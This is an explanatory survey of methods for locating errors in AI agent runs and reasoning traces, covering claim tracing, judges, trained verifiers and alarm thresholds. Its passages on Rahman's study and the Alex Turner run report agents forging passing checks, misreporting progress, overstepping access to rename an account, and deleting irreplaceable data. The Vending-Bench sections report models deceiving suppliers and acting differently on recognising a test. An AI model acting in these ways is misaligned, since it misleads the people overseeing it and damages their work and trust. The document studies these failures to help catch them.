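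3. Specialist auditors re-examine doubtful claims about, for example, identities, calculations or the conditions in the question. Their main job is to remove false alarms.
4. The Dependency Tracer marks the passages that commit to an unsupported or contradicted claim, reuse it or put it in the final answer.

Suppose an agent has to find out which university library holds Joan Pettifer's doctoral thesis. This is its log:

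1. It finds a 1961 conference programme that lists "J. Pettifer, Edinburgh", and notes that she may have studied there.
2. It opens an obituary of the botanist Joan Pettifer, born in 1924, who wrote a field guide to British mosses. It concludes that this is the right person.
3. It writes that she took her doctorate at Edinburgh, and searches only that university's catalogue.
4. It finds a geology thesis from 1931 by a J. Pettifer, and writes that this is hers.
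5. It answers that the thesis is at Edinburgh and that visitors can borrow it.

The ledger contains four claims.

| Claim | First appears | First relied on | Used again | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The obituary is about the right person | Step 2 | Step 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | Direct |
| She took her doctorate at Edinburgh | Step 1, as a possibility | Step 3 | Steps 4 and 5 | Weak: the programme doesn't say where she studied |
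| The 1931 thesis is hers | Step 4 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Conflicting: she was about seven |
| Visitors can borrow it | Step 5 | Step 5 | | Missing |

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are errors. The wrong idea first appears in step 1, but that step isn't an error because the agent was still treating Edinburgh as a possibility. The contradiction in step 4 is the easiest error to see, but the run went wrong at step 3, when the agent began treating that possibility as a fact and stopped looking elsewhere.

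DRIFT grades claims only against what the run contains. If the agent had read on a web page that Pettifer took her doctorate at Edinburgh, DRIFT could grade the claim as directly supported even though the page was wrong.

### Results on TELBench

To test DRIFT, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, TELBench. They gave 465 research tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks, which produced 2,790 runs. They divided each run into passages that each had a single local aim, such as searching for a name or comparing candidates.

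Two language models from different developers proposed passages that might contain errors. Two experts from a pool of seven then checked the proposals against the run, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this. The experts counted a passage as an error only if a mistaken or unsupported judgement in it affected the path to the answer, so failed searches and tentative ideas didn't count. The experts read the whole run before deciding, but the models' proposals may still have influenced them.

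The experts found at least one error in 1,890 runs, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these as test cases, averaging about 12 passages each. The table compares DRIFT with simply prompting the same model to read the run and list the faulty passages. F1 measures how well the listed passages match the experts' list.

| Model checking the run | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
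|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 30 percentage points in both F1 and finding the first error. The results show gains of 17 to 33 points in F1 but only 4 to 13 in finding the first error. Even with DRIFT, the models located it in at most a quarter of runs, and in no more than 12% of the 400 hardest. Picking one of 12 passages at random would be right about 8% of the time.

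One of the published cases shows why the first error is hard to find. The agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions, and it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking them all. Later it matched a condition about the loser to the year that the winner, Zhao Xintong, turned professional. Most checkers flagged only that confusion, but the experts had marked the first error in the opening passage, where the agent introduced the final as a likely candidate. However, an early candidate is close to a tentative idea, which the labelling rules don't count as an error, so some of the low scores may come from an unclear boundary between a guess and a commitment.

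Every test case in TELBench contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often DRIFT would flag a run that has none. That false-positive rate matters to anyone who wants to use DRIFT as an alarm.

A run can end with the right answer and still contain errors. In the full set of 2,790 runs, 36.9% of the successful ones contained at least one error, compared with 97.3% of those that failed. In one successful run, the agent had to find an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported that it had confirmed the seven talks, but the run contained no searches by the helper. The main agent repeated the claim as verified and then gave the correct title. Many of the checkers found nothing wrong, perhaps because the answer was right.

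In these runs, the experts found errors in only 2.9% of the passages where agents searched for information, but in 60.5% of those where they chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where they wrote the final answer. This suggests that an observer with little time should start with the decisions and trace each one back to its evidence.

### ReasonDiag and the premise tree

ReasonDiag, a tool Chen and colleagues built for long reasoning traces, looks for evidence outside the text. It first splits a trace into sentences and keeps those that make a checkable claim (1,171 of 2,030 in its test). A language model then picks out the earlier sentences that each claim relies on, and these links form a tree of premises and conclusions.

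The tool then checks the claim's facts and logic. To check the facts, a program called Loki turns the claim into web searches and sorts the results by whether they support it, refute it or are irrelevant. To check the logic, a language model translates the claim and its premises into formulas, and a solver called Z3 tests them. The logic check is deliberately strict, so a step fails if it relies on even a small unstated assumption.

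Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that Hubble was launched in 1992, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The first step should fail the fact check because Hubble was launched in 1990. The subtraction can still pass the logic check because it follows from the first step. The tree shows that the subtraction rests on a false premise, and the display outlines it in red.

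On 13 annotated traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt. But only 31% of its flags were correct, compared with 43% for GPT-5, and its F1 was also lower (0.39 against 0.47). Chen and colleagues accept this because they think a missed error is worse for a user than a false alarm. With so many false alarms, though, someone still has to check most of the flags by hand.

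The tree that traces errors forward can also spread false alarms. About 44% of the false alarms were on steps that depended on an earlier step ReasonDiag had wrongly flagged. In one trace, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers (4 + 5 + 6 is 21 − 6, for example). Loki found a related but different statement and treated it as a refutation, which led to a series of 18 flagged steps. When many flags appear in a row, an observer should check the first premise they share before reading the rest.

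### Where claim checking fails

Many failures in checking claims come from the sources. ReasonDiag flags a step as a factual error when it finds no evidence or when its sources disagree, so it will treat recent, obscure and disputed facts as errors. Checking a report only against its own citations avoids searching for evidence but misses claims that have no citation. As Huang and colleagues point out, a cited source can also be outdated or chosen because it agrees with the writer.

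Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors too. *Stick to What You Know* gives the example of the extracted claim "He has appeared in numerous films", which can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. And when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same texts, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Leaving long claims whole is also risky, because evidence for one part can make the whole claim look supported.

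Splitting a claim into parts helps only if each part gets the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B judge complex rumours from Twitter. Splitting the rumours raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.63 when people supplied both the evidence and the correct label for each part. When they supplied the evidence but not the labels, F1 fell slightly to 0.55. On another dataset, giving the model the parts and all the evidence for the whole claim lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. Splitting makes a verdict easier to inspect, but these results give little reason to expect it to be more accurate.

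Omissions are harder to deal with because they leave no claim to check. A report might say that a drug worked in a trial without mentioning that it worked only in patients under 40. The trial supports that sentence, but the missing condition changes what a reader should conclude. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) gives claims like this a separate label because matching text to evidence doesn't catch them. Leaving things out can even raise a model's precision. Of the six models that Amatya and colleagues tested, the one with the highest precision averaged only 0.6 checkable claims per biography.

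DRIFT offers some protection against omissions. Its Claim Keeper lists the conditions in the question before listing the agent's claims, so a later pass can find a condition the agent never checked. This works only for stated requirements. Asking a model to look for gaps is less reliable, since the share of omissions that judges caught in Park and colleagues' tests depended heavily on the prompt.

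DRIFT still flags some harmless exploration as error. Between 57% and 69% of the passages it flagged were real errors, depending on the model and the difficulty of the runs. The false alarms included passages an agent was right to write, such as a note of a lead it hadn't yet checked.

Finally, the checker may make the same mistakes as the writer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images without saying which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. A checker from another developer is a better choice but still not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and those from the same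 developer. Adding more checkers may not help much. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that citation-checking tools with similar false-alarm rates tend to make the same mistakes.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models' wrong answers are easier for a checker to reject because they more often contain obvious faults, such as self-contradictions. A stronger model's wrong answers contain fewer of these faults, so a checker that did well on an older model's text may miss a larger share of the errors in text from a newer, stronger model.

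## Finding where an agent's run went wrong

An agent can take a hundred steps before it reports back, and one wrong step near the start can spoil the rest. To repair the run or decide how much of it to keep, an observer has to find that step. The claim-tracing tool DRIFT found the first error in at most a quarter of research runs. Judges do little better on agents that repair software or operate a computer, partly because many runs have no single step where they went wrong.

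### What counts as a first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal, which they call computer use, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Each step consists of a thought, an action and what the environment returned. A thought or action is wrong if it meets three conditions:

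- The agent commits to something, instead of only reading a file or a page.
- The commitment is wrong on the evidence the agent has at that point, without hindsight.
- It takes the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The first mistake in the five-step search for Joan Pettifer's thesis is step 3, where the agent settled on Edinburgh. If her obituary had wrongly listed Edinburgh, step 3 would not count as a mistake, because the agent would have had good evidence for choosing it.

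In practice, the researchers allow for a later step that makes up for the error, so a run can contain a mistake and still solve the task. The third condition, taken literally, would rule out such recovery.

Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

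The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. If two people would agree on half the runs by chance, a kappa of 0.77 means that they agreed on about 88%, which is good for such long records. However, for the science runs at least, the annotation tool displayed suggestions from language models, which may have drawn the annotators towards the same step.

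### What agents did after a mistake

After a first mistake, the agents recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% they carried on with new actions or declared the task done. Rahman and colleagues call not recovering, not noticing and carrying on the "failure signature", but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of these runs, compared with about 19% expected if the three were unrelated.

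The overall figures obscure a difference between software agents and computer-use agents. The software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the fault. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Within each domain, the recovery rates of agents that noticed a mistake and agents that didn't were within two percentage points of each other, so an agent's remark that it has made an error is no evidence that it went on to fix it.

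Wrong steps also came in clusters. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. As with follow-on errors in a single text, hard tasks may account for some of this clustering.

These clusters of wrong steps are probably short. If the chance of another wrong step stayed the same throughout a cluster, the average cluster would last 2.4 steps in computer use and 1.7 in software. After a cluster ends, an agent can take sensible steps on a false basis, which helps explain why about 84% of failed runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct. Reading the last few steps is therefore a poor way to check a run.

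The most conspicuous errors are often consequences of something earlier. Faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejected, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Faults in reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. (Language models sorted the mistakes into these families, and two of them agreed with a kappa of 0.66.)

About 43% of the failed runs had no identifiable first mistake, because they went wrong gradually. An observer who insists on finding one in such a run will blame a step that did little harm.

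### How well judges find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues used these runs to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark with 1,423 runs and 44,341 labelled steps. They asked six models to name the first mistake or say that there was none. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | First mistake found, software | Within three steps, software | First mistake found, computer use | Faulty software runs flagged | Sound software runs flagged |
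|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |

A faulty software run had 28 steps on average, and a random guess among 28 steps would be right about 4% of the time. The judges did much better, and the best two came within three steps of the mistake in nearly half the runs, which is close enough to save a reader a lot of time.

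The judges' results give little reason to think that they could reliably tell faulty runs from sound ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, because the best F1 was 88.2% for computer use and 69.9% for software. But three-quarters of the computer-use runs in the benchmark were faulty, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. On software it would score 67.5%, higher than five of the six judges. By the same calculation as in the table, the judges flagged between 51% and 79% of the sound computer-use runs.

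All the judges did better on the science runs, where GPT-5.5 found 63.2% of first mistakes. Those runs were much shorter, but only 38 of them were faulty and the tasks were different. The paper also says that accuracy falls with length within each domain, but the text has only a placeholder where it should cite the figure showing this.

### Scout, a small trained verifier

To find out whether a model can learn this skill, Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters. They first gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels and had it explain why each step in a training run was right or wrong. Scout learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 runs. They then trained it on the same runs with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the labels.

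The reward had to allow for the fact that most steps are correct. Take a run of 30 steps with three wrong ones. A verifier that calls every step correct gets all 27 correct steps right and misses all three wrong ones, so the average of its two success rates is 50%. Scout's reward multiplies the two rates instead, which gives this useless verifier zero. A verifier that catches two of the three wrong steps and accepts 24 of the 27 correct ones gets 0.67 × 0.89 = 0.59. For a faulty run, the full reward is

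reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

The second term gives the model something to learn from before it can find any of the wrong steps.

On 258 runs kept out of training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges, though the text doesn't give Scout's exact score. It was also more accurate than they were on the science runs, even though it had trained only on software and computer use.

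The researchers then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The first column is for Claude Opus 4.6. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain there is seven or eight tasks. On the software benchmark, a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 76.8% of the time, only 1.2 points below Scout's result. The gain on the science tasks was from 50.1% to 53.2%. Choosing an attempt only requires ranking whole runs, so these gains don't show that Scout found the right step in each.

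### Newer judges and the step that cost the run

Stronger models have appeared since the TRAVERSE tests. The closest newer scores are in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). Shen, Tang and colleagues gave the TRAVERSE instructions to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, along with the older GPT-5.5 and o3. They used new software runs, so the results aren't directly comparable with the table of judges. They also asked whether the step a judge names is the one that made the agent fail the task.

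To answer that, they restored the exact state of the computer after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed is the value of the run at that point. The drop at step t is

drop = value before step t − value after step t

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The search for Pettifer's thesis might look like this, with 20 invented continuations from each point.

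| Continue after | Successes | Value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | |
| Step 1: notes that she may have studied at Edinburgh | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Step 2: finds the right obituary | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Step 3: settles on Edinburgh | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Step 4: attributes a 1931 geology thesis to her | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Step 5: gives the answer | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

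Step 4 contains the plainest blunder, but by then the search had little chance of success.

Shen and colleagues used about 331 continuations per run to measure how the agent's chance of success changed during 47 failed runs by an agent built on a Qwen model. Only seven of the four judges' 188 answers named the decisive step. The judges named 95 different steps, and the agent's chance of success didn't drop at 64 of them. The two GPT-6 judges named a mistake in all but one of the failed runs, but they also named a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A successful run can contain a mistake that didn't stop the agent from succeeding, but a human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, using the same rubric, each found a mistake in at most one of the ten.

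These results understate the judges' accuracy. Of the 47 failures, 30 were gradual, with no single step responsible for most of the loss. Even the full measuring procedure found the exact decisive step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, it would often miss a true drop of 0.1 in the agent's chance of success. The TRAVERSE rubric also doesn't count a passive read as a mistake, but 81% of the decisive steps were reads. In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero when a file search led it to the wrong part of the program. A human annotator's labels had a similar problem, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested.

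The first mistake therefore shows where the agent departed from its evidence, while the decisive step shows where it lost the task. *DoVer* (2025) gives another reason not to expect a single faulty step, because several different changes could each rescue the same failed run. Some judges also seem to name a consequence of the error instead of the error itself. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1 matched the labelled step in 3.30% of runs when it read the whole run at once. Many of its answers named a later step caused by the same error, such as submitting the answer. A structured procedure that checks for particular kinds of failure raised its accuracy to 31.35%.

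The distinction matters in practice if a system acts on the judge's answer. Shen and colleagues estimated that expected success would rise from 0.44 to 0.57 if a controller abandoned a run and started again whenever a fresh attempt had clearly better prospects. Starting again at the step a judge named would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because following the newest judges would have meant abandoning most of the successful runs too.

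In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first change to the code, so an observer who starts with the changes will often start too late.

### Evidence that no agent used

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields. Errors began at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the final symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run.

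In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received the evidence and did nothing with it. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the contrary evidence was already in the record when the error began.

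Noticing a problem didn't help these systems much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. A typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief.

No human checked a sample of Claude's records, but people had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs. The origin Claude identified matched that step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. The study covers only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain unused evidence, so the 72% doesn't show how well unused evidence would predict failure.

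The paper illustrates the problem with a run from outside the sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user settings to rename its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

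Each status report gave a normal reason for the delay. The error showed up only in the earlier actions, and two observations in the run revealed it. An observer could have stopped the run about 80 turns earlier by checking who had received the message.

### How success declines with length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks to see whether agents' success falls as it would at a constant error rate (r^H for H steps of reliability r). In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time.

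| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so DeepSeek-V3's 67% at eight steps should fall to 45% at 16. It fell to 27%. The gap may be chance, since the published rates seem to come from only 15 attempts. But accuracy per step also fell across the longer runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

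Mittal's predictions for real work are unreliable. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and predicts 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. But at that reliability, the formula gives 2% over eight steps and almost zero over a hundred. The models are also old, and current ones may decline at a different rate.

Developers often shorten an agent's history to save money, but success declined faster over the same number of steps when the agent saw a shortened history than when it saw the full one. Shortening may remove results that the agent needs later. If a system trims its agents' history, an observer should check whether the agent could still see the evidence for a belief when it acted on that belief.

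Judges may also get worse as runs get longer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of three older judges of web agents, two of them based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The paper doesn't claim that length alone caused the fall, and the longest group includes runs that reached the step limit, but a judge's accuracy on short runs is still a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones.

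### Vending machines

The best-known examples of agents derailing come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine business with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but one of its five runs lasted only about 18 simulated days. In that run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It then decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept appearing, it wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Later, when told to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for the police.

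Other models made the same initial mistake and then failed in different ways. The worst run by o3-mini went wrong after it too assumed that goods in transit had arrived. It eventually began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery, concluded that the supplier had cheated it, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

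The agent's later messages were obviously absurd, but the mistake that led to them looked reasonable. The agent assumed its order had arrived because the expected delivery date in the supplier's email had come. Checking the inventory again later that day would have corrected the mistake. The models' failures were not simply a result of running out of memory either, since the day a model stopped selling had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day its memory filled up, though this was across just nine models.

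Current models do far better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run the business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

Trouble in the newer runs can be harder to recognise. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report about a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 finished 12th on a benchmark. The model identified the run as a test and recalled details of the original paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the benchmark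 does include dishonest suppliers. An observer therefore has to check whether each supplier had done anything to justify the model's decision to order less.

### The agent's account and the record

An agent can leave out or invent what matters most in its final report. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. This happened mostly in open-ended tasks where no automatic test could expose it.

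A true report of success can also hide serious damage. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it found. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the task as solved. The researchers' audit found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task. In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. More than half of these actions were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct, so searching for the first mistake would not have found them. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

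Judges have trouble with this kind of damage too. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks, and all the main judges were worse at identifying harmful side effects than any other type of failure.

Sometimes the final answer doesn't come from an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 58 runs from a public collection in which one agent coordinated several others. In 25 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software printed a final answer instead. In 21 of those runs, the collection's labels identify one of the other agents as the source of the failure.

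The reasoning an agent writes as it works is closer to the action than its final report is, but it isn't a full record of what produced the action. The same study found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of its 95 failed runs, again according to Claude. A reader can spot a mismatch by comparing the two, but an omission is harder to catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as an evaluation without writing this down. If the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the summary may leave out more.

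Rahman and colleagues report that agents never noticed a mistake in 38.5% of runs, but they counted an agent as noticing only if it wrote that it had. Some agents may have registered the problem without mentioning it.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an agent writes that its figures are simulated, an observer has good reason to distrust the result, but an agent may also invent figures without saying so.

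Text that an agent sends to others needs the same caution. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Someone who read only the emails couldn't tell a real price history from an invented one, but the run contains the prices the agent actually paid.

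### An order for reading a run

These findings suggest an order in which to read a run, though no study has tested it as a whole.

1. Compare the task the agent worked on with the task the user set. In about a fifth of the 59 runs by one system in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the error was there from the start, mostly because a manager agent had passed on a garbled or different task.
2. Read the actions and what the environment returned, before any summary. List everything the agent changed, deleted or sent, and ask whether the task required it.
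3. Find the early commitments. Look for the point where the agent stopped considering alternatives, including what it read just before that. In the studies of origins and decisive steps, the median fell between 18% and 28% of the way through.
4. For each belief that later steps depend on, find the latest observation that bears on it. Where the environment allows, check again, since an order may have arrived or a file may have changed.
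5. Read the final report last, and match each claim to an action and its result.

In the Alex Turner run, checking the second item would turn up two changes in the company's chat system, a renamed account and a message. Nothing in the task supports the name change or the choice of recipient. For the fourth item, an observer would compare the agent's belief that Alex had received the question with the name of the person who actually received it. An observer who started with the agent's latest status report would learn only that the agent was waiting for a reply.

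Claude's records in the 95-run study offer some support for the fourth item. According to them, an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, and checking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95, because in most of the others the plan or the instructions were already wrong. These are judgements, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. A judge that reads every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm.

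## Setting an alarm and acting on it

Every check described so far misses some errors and flags some correct text. Whether a check is worth using depends on how common errors are, how often it runs, and what someone does when it raises an alarm.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 5% of texts are faulty, and a check catches 69% of those but also flags 15.5% of the sound ones, as readers did with contradictions in short arguments. Of 1,000 texts, 50 are faulty, and the check flags about 35 of them. It also flags about 147 of the 950 sound texts, so only 19% of its alarms are right. In general,

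share of alarms that are right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of texts that are faulty), c is the share of faulty texts the check catches and f is its false alarm rate.

When 5% of texts are faulty, a flagged text is nearly four times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, but someone still has to read about five flagged texts to find one faulty one. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 3.6% before even half the flagged texts were faulty. If half of all texts were faulty, 82% of those flagged by the same check would be faulty, so results from a test set full of errors don't carry over to ordinary use.

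Base rates vary enormously between real systems. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents at Meta whose classifiers found a fault, such as a loop or an ignored instruction, in 29% of about 43,000 runs. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding runs for signs of misalignment, and about 1,000 conversations, or at most about one in 10,000, set off moderate alerts. Many of those were deliberate tests. At such a base rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of sound runs would raise at least a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

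### False alarms over a long run

A check that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes at different steps are independent, the share of sound 33-step runs with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98³³ = 49%.

For 100 steps it is 87%. To keep it at 5% over 33 steps, the rate per step would have to be 0.16%.

The mistakes usually aren't independent, because an unusual but sound task may look suspicious from start to finish. The average stays at 0.66 false alarms per run, but dependence changes how they are spread across runs. If false alarms come in bursts of three, about 20% of sound runs have at least one. If every step of a run gets the same verdict, 2% do, and if false alarms never occur twice in one run, 66% do. The rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how many sound runs will set off the alarm.

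Measuring false alarms over whole runs is safer. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses past runs that ended in a correct answer. It takes the most suspicious score from each and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these scores exceed it. Each run contributes one number, so it doesn't matter how its steps depend on each other. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of correct runs will set off the alarm, an observer needs at least 59 correct runs to set the threshold, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With only 59, the threshold has to be the highest score in the set. New runs must also resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

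A threshold on the worst step can miss a run that looks slightly bad throughout. E-valuator therefore divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failed run by their likelihood in a successful one. On one set of questions, with up to 40% false alarms allowed, the worst-step threshold on the original scores caught 36% of failed runs and flagged 12% of successful ones. The ratio caught 78% and flagged 31%. Part of that gain comes from raising more alarms, and few people would accept false alarms on 31% of successful runs. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping suspicious runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share solved from 57% to 49%.

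### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. An observer who knew the probability of a fault should flag an item when

probability of a fault > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being faulty. Most detectors' scores aren't probabilities, though, so it is often easier to compare two settings by counting the mistakes each one makes.

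Park and colleagues' model judge caught 79% of omissions with 20% false alarms when given definitions of the errors. When also told to look for missing premises, it caught 90% with 50% false alarms. It might, for example, check 1,000 reports, of which 5% have an omission.

| Instructions | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 39.5 | 10.5 | 190 |
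| Also look for missing premises | 45 | 5 | 475 |

The stricter instructions catch 5.5 more omissions but raise 285 more false alarms, or 52 for each extra omission caught. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, that is almost nine hours of work for each extra omission caught. This may be worth it for a drug safety report but probably not for an internal newsletter. If 30% of the reports had an omission, the work would fall to about an hour.

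### Combining checks

An observer with two checks can act when either one raises an alarm or only when both do. Suppose each catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of sound texts. If their mistakes are unrelated, acting on either alarm catches 84% of errors and flags 19% of sound texts, while requiring both catches 36% and flags 1%. If the two checks make exactly the same mistakes, both rules catch 60% and flag 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

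Language models used as judges are closer to the second case than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many such judges joined the panel, it could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

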